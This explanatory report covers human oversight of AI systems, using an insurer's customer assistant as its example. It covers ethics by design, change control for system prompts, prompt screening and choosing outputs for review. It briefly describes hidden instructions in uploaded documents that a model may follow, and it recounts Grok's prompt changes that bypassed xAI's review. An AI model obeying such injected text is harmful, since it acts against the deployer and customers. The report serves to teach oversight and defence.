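# Human oversight of AI prompts, outputs and outcomes in organisations: ethics by design and hybrid review

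## What is ethics by design, and what are people supposed to check?

Ethics by design is a way of building technology in which developers turn ethical values into requirements and tasks, and treat those requirements like any others, such as speed or security. Most work on it concerns artificial intelligence (AI). It is usually paired with human oversight, which means that people can understand, supervise and control an AI system during its development and after launch. Organisations that want to use AI are often told they need both.

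Ethics by design and human review depend on each other, because people can only check what the developers have made visible. For example, reviewers need stored answers to examine, and customers need a way to report mistakes.

### Prompt, output and outcome

An insurer's website might have an assistant that answers 10,000 customer questions a month using a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text). If one in fifty answers contains a serious error, the assistant gives 200 such answers a month.

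In one of the 200, a woman asks whether her father's home insurance covers damage from a pipe that burst in his flat while he was in hospital. The flat had been empty for forty days by then. The policy covers the damage because the current terms allow a home to be empty for up to sixty days. But the assistant uses last year's booklet, where the limit was thirty, and replies that the damage is not covered. The reply is polite and clear. She passes it on to her father, who pays for the repairs himself and never files a claim.

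Somebody could have looked for the mistake in several places. One is the prompt, which is everything the model receives as text or files, although people often use the word for the user's question alone. Here the prompt also included the insurer's standing instructions, which apply before any user writes (the system prompt), and a booklet that the software fetched for the model to work from. The question and the standing instructions were fine, but the booklet was out of date.

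The output is whatever the system produces, which here is an answer but in other systems may be a draft, a score, a recommendation or an action. The outcome is what happens to people and the organisation because somebody used the output. Here, a man has lost money and the insurer has wronged a customer without knowing it.

A check at one of these points can easily miss what is obvious at another. The woman's question looks fine on its own, and someone who reads the answer will spot the error only if they know the current terms. The claims department has nothing to review because there is no claim.

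The field has standard terms for the parties in this story. The software company that sold the assistant to the insurer is the provider, the party that develops an AI system or has it developed. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. (An insurer that built its own assistant would be both.) The daughter is an end user because she dealt with the system directly, and so is a call-centre employee who looks up answers with it. The father is an affected person because the system helped to decide something about him, although he never used it. The law gives providers and deployers different duties. The distinction also matters in practice because the parties know different things. The provider knows how the model tends to go wrong, the insurer knows its own policies, and only the family knows that the flat flooded.

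Strictly speaking, the assistant made no decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook in preprint (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026), distinguishes between a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution, because different people answer for each. It adds that when somebody adopts a recommendation without using any judgement, responsibility for the recommendation and the decision merges. Something like that happened here when the assistant's answer worked as a refusal, though nobody at the insurer had refused anything.

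### Where the overseer stands

People usually describe oversight by where the overseer stands in relation to the "loop" of the system's work. A person in the loop approves each case before it takes effect. A person on the loop watches the system run and steps in on exceptions. A person over the loop sets the goals and reviews the overall results. *Define Human Oversight Points*, AI Forum NZ's guide for New Zealand organisations, calls this last position "human-in-command".

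Darapaneni and colleagues give each position a typical way of failing, and the insurer shows why.

With a person in the loop, an employee would read every answer before the customer sees it. This is the strongest form of control and the slowest. Ten thousand answers a month is about one every four minutes, day and night. At that pace, reviewers start approving answers without properly checking them, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong) makes this worse.

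On the loop, the employee would watch live conversations while software flags the unusual ones. This keeps the service fast, but attention fades over a shift, and people learn to ignore alerts when there are too many. The software can also miss bad cases that look ordinary, as the exchange about the burst pipe did.

A manager over the loop would read a monthly report, which lets one person oversee a very large system. But a report showing that 98% of answers are in order may well look acceptable, and the father will have paid his plumber before anyone reads it. A manager in this position therefore notices harm to individuals late or not at all.

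Since every position has a weakness, Darapaneni and colleagues recommend layering them according to what is at stake. The insurer might have its board approve the assistant and review it each year, have staff monitor it daily, and have a person approve any answer about a large loss or to a vulnerable customer. One problem with layering is unclear escalation. Escalation means passing a case from the AI or a first reviewer to someone with more expertise or authority, and it fails when nobody is sure who that person is. AI Forum NZ advise organisations to decide these arrangements separately for each system, even when two systems are technically similar, because their use and potential impact can differ. They also want oversight to be "active and empowered, not symbolic", so the person needs the knowledge and authority to step in.

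"Hybrid" oversight has no settled definition. It can mean that software does part of the checking and people do the rest, or that an organisation combines precautions at design time with checks during use. Here it covers both, since the insurer will need some of each.

### Where ethics by design came from

The closest predecessor of ethics by design is privacy by design. Ann Cavoukian proposed it in 2006, when she was Ontario's privacy commissioner, according to *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI*, a 2024 report from the AI4People Institute, a European policy group. Ethics by design keeps two of her seven principles almost unchanged: to be proactive instead of reactive, and to embed the value in the design. It extends the approach from privacy to several values.

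Ethics by design assumes that technology is not neutral, which not everybody accepts. People who think it is neutral hold that ethical problems come from what people do with a tool. Supporters of ethics by design reply that some design choices have the same effect in almost any use. For example, an app that collects personal data and passes it on without asking will breach its users' privacy, whoever they are and whatever they wanted the app for.

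The phrase "ethics by design" started to catch on in AI around 2018. Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, explain that some researchers used it for machines that can reason about the ethics of their own decisions, while others meant that people should build ethical principles into the development process. This report uses only the second meaning.

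Politicians called for ethics by design before anyone had a full method for it. In *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a resolution passed by 572 votes to 54 with 45 abstentions, the European Parliament declared that any AI model in use should have ethics by design. Two EU-funded research projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, then set out to develop a method. Brey, Lundgren and colleagues (2019) produced the SHERPA version first, *Guidelines for the development and use of SIS* (smart information systems), with one set of guidelines for development and another for use. SIENNA (2021) kept that split in the title of its guidance document, "Ethics by Design and Ethics of Use for AI and Robotics".

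In November 2021 this work became guidance for people who apply for EU research money under the Horizon Europe programme. Dainow and Brey wrote the guidance, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), as part of a panel of experts at the European Commission's request. According to a disclaimer at the front, it is not official EU guidance and applicants are free not to use the method, although the word MUST appears in capitals throughout the text. The section on privacy also contains what looks like a reviewer's comment, left in by mistake, suggesting improvements. An insurer may borrow a good deal from the document, but it should not tell its board that it is following EU rules. It will also have to adapt the material, which was written for people who run research projects.

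### Six values, five steps and 63 tasks

The method starts from six values, which Dainow and Brey take largely from an expert group that had advised the Commission on trustworthy AI:

- human agency, which covers people's autonomy, dignity and freedom
- privacy and data governance
- fairness
- individual, social and environmental well-being
- transparency
- accountability and oversight.

A development team then applies these in five steps. The first is assessment, in which the team compares the system's purpose with the values. An assistant designed to talk insurance customers out of their claims would fail because its purpose is to manipulate them, and the team should rethink the project or drop it. In the second step, instantiation, the team turns the values into characteristics that this particular system should have. Mapping then turns those characteristics into concrete procedures and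 actions, which may be software functions, ways of organising data or rules for staff. In the application step, the team fits these into its existing way of working, since most companies already have one and will not give it up. In the last step, implementation, the team carries out the procedures and actions, which takes most of the time.

To help with the last two steps, Dainow and Brey divide the development of any AI system into six phases and list numbered tasks for each, 63 in total.

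| Phase | Tasks | An example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of objectives | 2 | Ask customers and claims staff what could go wrong with the assistant |
| Specification of requirements | 5 | Assess the ethical risks and name the people who will deal with them |
| High-level design | 21 | Plan how an employee can override the assistant |
| Data collection and preparation | 6 | Examine past customer letters for bias before using them |
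| Detailed design and development | 21 | Build the controls that log the assistant's answers |
| Testing and evaluation | 8 | Find out whether customers understand what the assistant can and cannot do |

The phases do not have to run in this order, and a team that works in short cycles will repeat several of them many times. Not every task applies to every system. Dainow and Brey compare a system that approves personal loans, which must be able to explain each decision in terms a person can read, with one that manages appointments, which needs less transparency. The insurer's assistant falls between the two. Like the appointment system, it only gives information, but a wrong answer can cost someone as much as a refused loan.

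Two thirds of the tasks belong to the two design phases, and only two tasks belong to the phase in which the team asks what the system is for. Those two matter a lot because the project can still be called off easily at that stage. Dainow and Brey say that a project whose aim is fundamentally incompatible with the values should not go ahead, but a team that works through the list will spend nearly all its effort on how to build the system.

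### One requirement, from value to test

For example, under the value of transparency, Dainow and Brey require that users know when they are dealing with an AI system, especially one that imitates human conversation.

At the insurer, the requirement first matters when the team writes its specifications. The developers compare their plan with the list of ethical requirements and find that the chat window has no way to tell customers what they are talking to. They add to the specification that the system must inform users that it is an AI. Based on the same value, they also add a broader rule that nothing in the interface or the answers should pass for a human.

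In high-level design, the developers review every planned feature with this in mind. Suppose the marketing department wants to call the assistant Sophie, give her a photograph, and add a short pause before each answer, as if someone were typing. Any of these could mislead people, so the developers must remove or offset each one. A label may not be enough, because Dainow and Brey point out that some people do not know what the word "chatbot" means and will take a labelled chatbot for a person. The developers decide to put a plain sentence at the top of the window, and they program it in the build phase.

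During testing, the developers confirm that the sentence appears on every kind of screen, and the method also has them test whether users understand it. If nine out of fifty trial customers still believe that Sophie works at the insurer, the system has failed the requirement, although the notice works as built. Dainow and Brey want developers to treat such a failure as seriously as a bug. They consider a system unfinished if it fails an ethical requirement, even if it does everything its owners wanted.

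This is probably the method at its best. In a few steps, it turns "transparency", a word anyone can agree with, into a requirement that can be tested. Meeting that requirement may not help the customer, though, because the daughter may have known she was writing to a machine and still believed it.

### What the designers leave for the overseers

Some of the requirements exist so that people can monitor the system later. Because they don't help the system do its main job, an insurer under time pressure will be tempted to cut them.

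One thing to check is whether people can intervene. Dainow and Brey want operators, and as far as possible end users, to be able to control and direct a system's basic operations. They also want developers to explain how people will understand the system's decisions and how they can override them. For the insurer, this might mean that an employee can take over a conversation or block a topic, and that a customer can ask for a human being. Anyone with compelling reasons why oversight is unnecessary can claim an exemption, but must still provide this explanation.

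On more serious matters, such as a person's health, private life or individual rights, no AI system should decide on its own, without human oversight and a possibility of redress. Under a later, stricter version of the method, an AI may recommend, but a human must always make the final decision on an important personal, moral or political issue. A rule like this works well for a system that approves or rejects claims, but it does much less for the father with the burst pipe, because his case never reached a decision.

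Overseers also need records, so the design should include a way for the system to log its decisions in a form that people can read and check when a customer complains or an auditor calls. In the father's case, a useful record would include the question, the standing instructions in force that day, the booklet the software fetched and the answer. Without the booklet, a reviewer could see that the answer was wrong but not why. Developers have to plan for logging early because many parts of the system must write to the log, and it is very hard to add this to a finished product.

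Keeping records can, however, conflict with another value on the list. Dainow and Brey warn that error logs can needlessly expose personal data. The log of this conversation shows that a named man was in hospital for weeks and that his home was empty. An insurer that stores every conversation for oversight holds sensitive information about its customers, and it needs to decide who may read it, for how long, and with how much removed. The method calls for both keeping records and protecting personal data, but it does not rank them.

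Finally, the tasks include a process through which staff and outsiders can report risks or biases, before and after launch. Dainow and Brey also ask developers to consider how the organisation will evaluate complaints, address them and report back to those who made them. They note that ethical problems often arise because a system affects people nobody expected it to affect. A "was this helpful?" button under the answer would let the daughter, who found it helpful, give feedback, but would give her father no way to report a problem.

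None of this works unless somebody has the job of acting on what comes in. Dainow and Brey suggest that a senior developer could handle ethical matters part-time in a small company, while a large one might have a department for them, represented on the board. Either way, these people need the authority to enforce their decisions.

### How much the method can promise

Ethics by design is meant to make a finished system more likely to respect a value by having developers consider that value during design. It does not guarantee this, because the way people later use a system can override the efforts of those who built it. The requirements are also open to interpretation. "Safe to use", for example, does not tell a programmer what to write. The wording is deliberately vague because nobody can foresee every application of AI.

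Because of this vagueness, fairness at the insurer could mean that the assistant handles every question by the same procedure. It could also mean that customers who write badly get wrong answers no more often than customers who write well, which would take far more testing. The method leaves the choice to the organisation, which also pays for the testing. An insurer could therefore choose the cheaper meaning, complete every task and truthfully report that it had practised ethics by design.

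A long list of tasks may also encourage box-ticking. The guidance itself gives some support for this worry, because Dainow and Brey's checklist for a system's objectives requires an explanation only for a "no" answer. A team that ticks "yes" beside the statement that end users are aware of the AI does not have to say how it knows. Dainow and Brey call the checklist a supporting tool, for use with the rest of the guidance, but tools like this tend to replace the work they were meant to support. Darapaneni and colleagues make the same complaint about impact assessments, which they think turn into checklists that people rarely revisit.

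The authors argue that engineers need tasks more than philosophical deliberation. Few engineers have learned to analyse ethical problems, and telling them to reflect harder will not change that. But they know how to work with frameworks for things like reliability, so a similar framework for ethics has a decent chance of becoming part of their daily work. The authors say routine issues, such as bias or the handling of personal data, need only limited reflection. For special issues, which belong to a particular project, they recommend that an ethicist assess the project early, together with the developers.

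This is a good answer for something like the AI notice. It is weaker for a question such as whether an assistant should tell people what their insurance covers at all, if one answer in fifty is seriously wrong. The assistant looks like a routine customer-service tool, so someone has to notice that it raises a special issue. An ethicist is the person most likely to notice, but Dainow and Brey recommend involving one only where one is available. Otherwise the job falls to the engineers, who Dainow and Brey say lack the training.

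Another complaint is that the method takes too much work. The authors reply that a development project can take several person-years, so even half a percent of the time could amount to weeks or months. But half a percent of five person-years is only five to six working days, or about forty minutes for each of the 63 tasks, which is too little for an ethical risk assessment or a proper test with customers. Their point that a team only has to learn the method once is more convincing. A company that is serious about the method should still budget for much more than half a percent.

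It is hard to say how well ethics by design works in practice. In October 2021 Jansen and colleagues, who promote the approach, acknowledged that it had few actual use cases yet. Their project had run two training courses that month, with 39 and 31 people attending. Dainow and Brey do not compare systems built with the method to systems built without it. The case for it rests on the plausible argument that early corrections are easier than late ones, and on the record of older "by design" approaches.

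The most far-reaching criticism is that ethics by design does too little even if it works as intended. The philosophers Wang and Blok make this case in *Why putting artificial intelligence ethics into practice is not enough* (2025), using Brey and Dainow's 2023 account of ethics by design as one of their examples. They borrow an image from the philosopher Marilyn Frye. If you study a birdcage one wire at a time, you will never understand why the bird does not fly away, because no single wire would stop it. Ethics by design, they argue, similarly examines the data, the algorithm and the output text one at a time, so it can remove bias from a dataset without addressing the inequality that caused it. Worse, a company may then present its product as trustworthy and use the completed checklist to deflect scrutiny, which critics call "ethics washing".

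If the insurer's assistant became nearly perfect and the company closed its telephone line as a result, customers who cannot explain a problem in writing would have nowhere to go. People reviewing the assistant's answers would not notice, because these customers would not be asking it anything. A thoughtful team might catch the problem, since Dainow and Brey tell developers to look for harm to groups beyond what bias in the algorithm causes, but developers do not decide whether to close the telephone line.

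Wang and Blok also dispute the choice of values. Defenders of the method point to a broad international consensus behind the six values. Wang and Blok answer that Western governments and companies wrote most of the guidelines behind that consensus, and that a value like autonomy may mean something different, or count for less, in cultures that put the group first. The method allows organisations to add or remove values, but those that do must work out the matching tasks themselves. For a European insurer, the dispute over values is probably less urgent than the one over the birdcage. Wang and Blok still consider the method essential for problems within a particular system, but want reflection on the wider structures added to it.

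### Why use needs its own guidance

Everything so far assumes that the organisation builds the system, but the insurer bought its assistant. The insurer had no part in choosing the training data, and most of the 63 tasks were over before it signed the contract.

Dainow and Brey hold an organisation responsible for the ethical state of any AI system it uses, even one that somebody else built, because the same software can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. For example, an organisation may use the same language model to draft internal memos and to tell policyholders what they are entitled to. The EU's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), a guide for applicants for EU grants, warns that how an AI system is deployed or used may change its ethical characteristics, so the question arises even in projects that develop no AI of their own.

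The second half of the 2021 guidance covers "ethics of use", from planning to daily operation. At the planning stage, the organisation sets aside money and names the people in charge. Dainow and Brey caution against assuming that whoever looked after ethics during development is the right person to do so during use. When the organisation buys a system, it should prefer a developer who practises ethics by design, and check the developer's claims itself as far as it can. It can start by asking the vendor to explain its oversight arrangements and show samples of its documentation. At launch, the organisation trains staff and updates its own policies. It then monitors the system, because some ethical characteristics may only appear once people use it. Monitoring should also catch function creep, the gradual spread of a system into jobs that nobody assessed, such as an assistant for policy questions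 that ends up handling complaints.

This half is much shorter and less detailed than the first. It runs to about three pages, has no numbered tasks, and addresses research projects. For companies, Dainow and Brey refer readers to guidelines from 2019 that cover particular units and roles in an organisation. The AI4People Institute later partly filled this gap. Its version of the method, written for public and private organisations of any size, includes monitoring after launch as a separate phase.

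The father's case shows why those three pages matter. The provider may have done everything well. At launch, the booklet was correct, the notice was clear and the logs worked. Then the insurer changed the terms of its home policy and sent the new booklet to its customers and call centre, but forgot about the assistant. A developer would have found no flaw in the design. The insurer needed to make someone responsible for replacing the assistant's file.

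## What can checking prompts catch?

An organisation that checks prompts has to control its own instructions to the model and also look at what users type and upload. A careless line in the insurer's system prompt can affect all 10,000 answers in a month, while a customer's message usually affects only one. Reading customers' messages also exposes their private information, whereas reading the system prompt does not.

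### Change control for the system prompt

A system prompt is ordinary text, and anyone with access can rewrite it in a minute. Software teams use a routine called change control to keep people from altering important code carelessly, and it suits prompts just as well. It has five parts:

- an owner, who answers for the text
- a version history, which records who changed what, when and why
- approval by a second person
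- a fixed set of test questions, which the team runs before each change
- a way to roll back, which means restoring the previous version quickly.

Suppose customers complain that the assistant sounds cold, so a customer-service manager adds "Be more reassuring" to the system prompt. A man then asks whether his insurance covers a kitchen floor that has rotted because of a slow leak. The policy excludes gradual damage, and the assistant would have told him so before the change. Now it tells him not to worry because his policy protects his home against water damage, and he orders a new floor.

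Under change control, the owner would ask why the manager wants the change, and the complaints would be a good reason. The version history would record the new line but not stop it. The second person would see three words that seem harmless and do not mention cover, and would probably approve them.

The test questions should catch the problem. Say the team has sixty questions with agreed answers, and fifteen of them concern things the policy excludes. The assistant states the exclusion all fifteen times with the old prompt, but with the new one, four of its answers suggest that the policy will pay. The change fails the test, so the manager tries a longer instruction that tells the assistant to be warm but to say plainly what the policy excludes. The team then runs all sixty questions again, because the new wording could have made other answers worse.

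A team that had collected only its sixty most common questions might have missed this. The set needs questions whose right answer is disappointing. The team should also ask each question several times, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, according to MBIE's *Use and outputs* (guidance from New Zealand's business ministry). If an error appears once in fifty attempts, a single attempt will miss it 98% of the time.

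If the change goes live anyway, the insurer can roll it back in minutes, but that does not help people who already have their answer. The assistant handles about 2,300 questions in a week. If the log records the prompt version for each conversation, the insurer can search that week's conversations for questions about exclusions and write to the customers. Without the version, it will struggle to find the people affected, such as the man with the kitchen floor.

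None of this would have helped the father with the burst pipe, because nobody had changed the system prompt. The insurer had changed its policy but hadn't updated the booklet. So the documents the software fetches need an owner too, and the team should run its tests whenever the policy terms change. Somebody also has to update the agreed answers. If the answer sheet still gives the limit as thirty days, the assistant will pass the test with the same wrong answer it gave the daughter.

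The insurer also depends on instructions it did not write. In *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date in August 2025, through the interface that businesses use to build their own products. The model gave it correctly. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the date in French. OpenAI was apparently adding a hidden prompt that his own did not replace.

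Most vendors do not publish such instructions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covers eight AI companies, of which only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts in November 2025. Anthropic's covered its own apps but not its interface for businesses. The insurer should therefore test the complete system and repeat the tests on a schedule, in case the vendor changes something without notice.

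Change control works better when each change has a recorded reason. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) propose a way to record these reasons for software that writes medication instructions in plain language. Reviewers link each finding to a numbered requirement, and the findings lead to new versions of the prompt templates. Anyone who later wonders why a line is in a template can trace it to the problem it was meant to solve. The researchers built the design but report no study with users, so it is unclear whether it leads to better prompts.

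### What happened to Grok's prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had repeated trouble with its prompts and has explained some of it in unusual detail. The company makes Grok, a chatbot that also replies to posts on the social network X.

In February 2025 an xAI employee added a line to Grok's prompt instructing the model to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The employee thought the change would help and did not ask anyone to confirm it, according to an xAI cofounder quoted in Fortune (2025). Users, who could read the prompt at the time, pointed out the line, and xAI reversed the change.

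Early on 14 May somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began giving answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that the change had circumvented its review process for prompts. According to The Decoder, the company restored the earlier prompt. IT-Online lists three measures that xAI announced. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees modifying the prompt without review, and keep a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers.

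xAI had a review process in May, but somebody could get around it. A rule like that only stops people who respect it. At the insurer, the software that publishes the system prompt should reject any version that a second person has not approved.

Less than two months later Grok failed again, in a way that such a lock would not necessarily prevent. On the night of 7 July, xAI updated code that feeds into the Grok bot on X. The update added old instructions to the text the model received, and the bot posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts. xAI's standard procedure included testing the bot's system prompt before release, according to its full statement, reproduced on the Dutch web page *groks instructies*. But approving and testing a prompt file is little use if other software adds to it afterwards,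 so the insurer needs to test and log the complete text that reaches the model.

To find the cause, xAI's staff removed parts of the instructions and compared the results. They blamed three lines. A reviewer might well have questioned the one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply, which sounds like good advice for any customer-service assistant. In a thread full of extremist posts, it made Grok echo them. Like "Be more reassuring", the line looks fine until someone tries it on a difficult case. (The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubts that the prompt explains everything, because a small change like this would not push other companies' models into racism.)

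xAI's staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the company did not switch the bot off until 3:13 that afternoon. The old instructions had been live for about 16 hours by then. The insurer should decide in advance who may shut the assistant down, so that nobody has to find a director first.

The public had little chance to catch the July error because the line about political correctness was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. Willison noticed this in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. A few days earlier, he had studied the published prompt and blamed different lines, a reasonable guess from the text he could see. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and he urged the company to automate the updates.

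It is doubtful whether xAI has kept its promise to publish. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute still reported regular releases, but by the end of April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, an undated page on a site that tracks code projects, describes xAI's collection as a year old and last changed six months earlier. xAI may have stopped updating it. The other two measures are hard to judge from outside, though the July failure counts against them.

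Change control also does little when the organisation itself chose the wrong instructions. In 2026 the British MP Jess Asato sued xAI over sexualised images of her that users had made with Grok. Her lawyers rely heavily on the system prompt, which they say told the model to "assume good intent" and placed no restrictions on adult or offensive content (JURIST, *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images*, 2026). They also quote an instruction not to help users who are clearly trying to commit crimes (NDTV, *UK Lawmaker Seeks Order To Stop Grok From Generating Sexualised Images*).

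The company, which has since changed its name, denies liability. Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker’s lawsuit* reports that its written defence, dated 29 October 2026, argues among other things that it did not determine what users typed. Whoever wins, the insurer should expect that a court may one day read its system prompt. The second person who approves a change therefore needs to be able to spot mistakes and to have a standard for judging the change, such as the requirements that ethics by design produces.

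### What users type and upload

Customers and call-centre employees often tell the assistant more than it needs to know. The daughter mentioned her father's hospital stay, and an employee might paste in a whole claims file to get a two-line summary. MBIE warns that some tools, particularly free or public ones, may share prompts and attachments with outside parties. Leaving out the name is not always enough, because someone could combine the other details with further information to identify the person.

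Prompts also show when people use a system for something nobody approved. An employee might ask the assistant whether a claim looks fraudulent, find the answer useful, and suggest that colleagues do the same. The assistant may be bad at detecting fraud, and nobody has checked whether it treats customers fairly. Reviewers who read the prompts could notice this use before it becomes a habit.

An uploaded document, such as a builder's estimate, could also contain instructions meant for the model, placed where a person would not notice them. The model receives both the estimate and the insurer's instructions as text, so it may follow the hidden instructions too. Filters can look for such passages but will miss some. It is safer to also limit what the assistant can do, especially if it is an AI agent that acts on the insurer's behalf.

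The most useful prompts to check may be ordinary ones that keep recurring. If eighty customers in a week ask how to add a lodger to their policy, the website probably explains it badly or not at all. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that planned for this. An early version of its support chatbot worked from the manuals, but its answers often differed from the way support staff solved problems. The company rebuilt it and gave the staff a web page where they could log unresolved questions, track gaps and update topics themselves. The account comes from the diaries of two engineers who built the chatbot, so it helps explain how such a log can work but is weaker evidence of how much it helps.

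### From software to human readers

The insurer's staff can't read every prompt, so software usually checks them first. It redacts each prompt by replacing card numbers, names and similar details with neutral labels. Filters then block some messages and flag others, for instance those containing medical details or requests outside the assistant's purpose. After the system logs the redacted conversation, people read the flagged prompts and a random sample of the rest.

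The assistant may need a policy number to answer, so the insurer can pass the number to the model and redact it only from the stored copy. The insurer should do this before writing anything to the log. Otherwise it builds up a large store of raw personal data, which redaction is meant to prevent.

Insurance customers often write about fires, injuries and deaths, so a filter designed for general conversation may flag hundreds of normal questions and make the few that matter hard to find. It will also miss problems its designers did not think of, so reviewers need the random sample too.

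Redaction can also remove facts the reviewer needs. Suppose the daughter had written that the flat had been empty since 3 March. A filter that removes all dates would protect her father a little, but the reviewer could no longer tell whether the policy covered him. The insurer could instead replace the date with the number of days the flat had been empty. Somebody who knows the policies has to help design the redaction, because a standard tool will not identify which facts affect cover.

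### Who may read the prompts, and for how long

Checking prompts protects customers from a bad assistant, but it also lets strangers read about their illnesses, debts and break-ins. A sensible policy at the insurer might let only a few trained reviewers read conversations, and only in redacted form. A reviewer who needs the original would have to give a reason, and the system would record who opened it.

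Employees need protection as well. Their prompts show what they don't know, how quickly they work and perhaps whether they have asked about sick pay. If managers can browse these prompts, some employees will switch to a chatbot on their own phones, where the insurer can't check anything. The insurer would do better to promise that it reads prompts to check the assistant, not to rate staff, and to set up a separate procedure for serious misuse.

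Deciding how long to keep prompts is harder. Deleting them after thirty days limits the damage from a leak, but the father may only learn eight months later that his policy covered the burst pipe. By then, the insurer would have no record of what its assistant told his daughter. As a compromise, the insurer could delete the original conversation after a month and keep the redacted copy for a year or two. A list of the prompt and booklet in use each day contains no personal data, so the insurer can keep it indefinitely.

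Users should also know before they type that the insurer stores conversations and that staff read some of them. A sentence in the chat window could tell them this and ask them to leave out details the assistant does not need. Such a notice is fair to the daughter, but it does not help her father, who never saw the chat window and whose hospital stay is now in the log.

The software vendor may also have a copy of the prompts and reasons to read them, such as looking for misuse of its model. Before signing, the insurer should find out how long the vendor keeps prompts and uploaded files, whether it trains models on them, and when its employees may read them. The terms can differ between a vendor's free chatbot and its business service, so the insurer has to check those for the exact product it is buying, and again when it renews the contract. If the vendor keeps prompts for longer than the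 insurer does, the insurer's promise to delete them after a month is misleading.

### Harmless prompts, wrong answers

Even a very careful reviewer of user prompts would have found nothing wrong with the daughter's question, though a filter might have flagged the word "hospital".

MBIE gives a similar case in an invented story about a skincare shop whose chatbot gave customers who complained incorrect information about their right to a refund. Asking for a refund is not suspicious, and the shop found out about the error only because customers telephoned.

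Good test questions would catch some errors like these, but customers will always ask questions that are not on the list. To find the rest, somebody who knows what the policy covers has to read the answers.

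## Which outputs should a person review, and how many?

At three minutes each, reading all 10,000 answers would take 500 hours a month, which is full-time work for about three people. If the insurer can't afford that, it needs a way to choose which answers to review. Its ordinary monitoring software won't flag the wrong ones, because they trigger no error message. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance* that such answers look like successes in standard monitoring.

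### Five routes to a reviewer

| Route | At the insurer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | An employee must approve every answer about a large loss | Errors in cases that nobody put on the list |
| Low confidence | The software holds back answers that the model rates below 70% | Errors that come with a high rating |
| Rule or second model | Software flags answers that contradict the policy booklet | Errors that no rule covers, or that both models make |
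| User's request | A customer clicks "ask a person to check this" | Errors that the customer does not suspect |
| Random sample | Software picks 450 answers a month by lot | Most individual errors, because it covers few answers |

The first four would probably have missed the answer about the burst pipe. The damage was not a large loss, and the booklet plainly gave a limit of thirty days, so the model would probably have rated its answer highly. A second model with the same booklet would have found that the answer matched it, and the daughter had no reason to ask for a check. Only the random sample could have caught the error. It had about a one in twenty chance of including the answer, and the reviewer would also have needed to know the current terms. So the second model should work from a copy of the policy that the insurer maintains separately from the assistant's files.

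Rules work better when they come from errors that reviewers have found. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech did this for an assistant that answers customers' questions about a referral programme. Professional assessors read 674 of the assistant's answers and found, for example, that it confused the customer who sends an invitation with the friend who receives it, and that it left out when a bonus would arrive. The team turned the findings into 14 yes-or-no checks and kept ten, each of which flagged more than 5% of the assistant's conversations and flagged the assistant significantly more often than human staff.

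T-Tech used the checks to train its model, but the insurer could use similar ones to decide which answers a person reads. The insurer should be careful with the 5% cut-off because it removes checks for rare errors, even serious ones.

### Can the model rate its own answers?

Asking a model to rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 100 takes almost no effort. If the ratings were well calibrated, nine in ten answers rated 90 would be correct, and the insurer could have a person review only the answers rated below a chosen cut-off.

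Models' ratings of their own confidence usually don't match their accuracy. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared models' ratings with their results on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. Answers with higher ratings were generally more accurate, but on the set that included images, all eight models were overconfident on average. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was 10 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and almost 60 for the worst model.

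Part of the problem comes from training. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model to follow instructions and satisfy human raters pushes its stated confidence even closer to certainty. The researchers also found that the models contain a fairly accurate internal signal of whether an answer is correct, but their stated confidence hardly reflects it. An insurer that rents its model through a vendor usually can't access that signal.

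A model can be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines four models that recommended items from catalogues and rated their own confidence. All four were underconfident about films, where they rarely made anything up, and overconfident about toys, where they did so about half the time or more. A confidence cut-off that worked in the vendor's demonstration may therefore be useless for questions about water damage. Before relying on the ratings, the insurer should have people label a few hundred of its own answers as right or wrong and count the errors at each confidence level.

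Poorly calibrated confidence ratings can still help to organise a sample. Choi and colleagues grouped answers by confidence, drew a random sample from each group, and weighted the results by group size. This works with bad ratings because they only sort the answers, while the estimate comes from human labels. In their simulations with 200 labels, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by about 2.5 points when larger groups got more of the labels, and by 4.6 points when every group got the same number, because too many labels went to tiny groups.

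### Can a second model judge the answers?

Many organisations have a second language model grade the answers of the first, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". It is fast and cheap but easy to overrate. At the insurer, 98% of the answers are fine, so a judge that approved every answer without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

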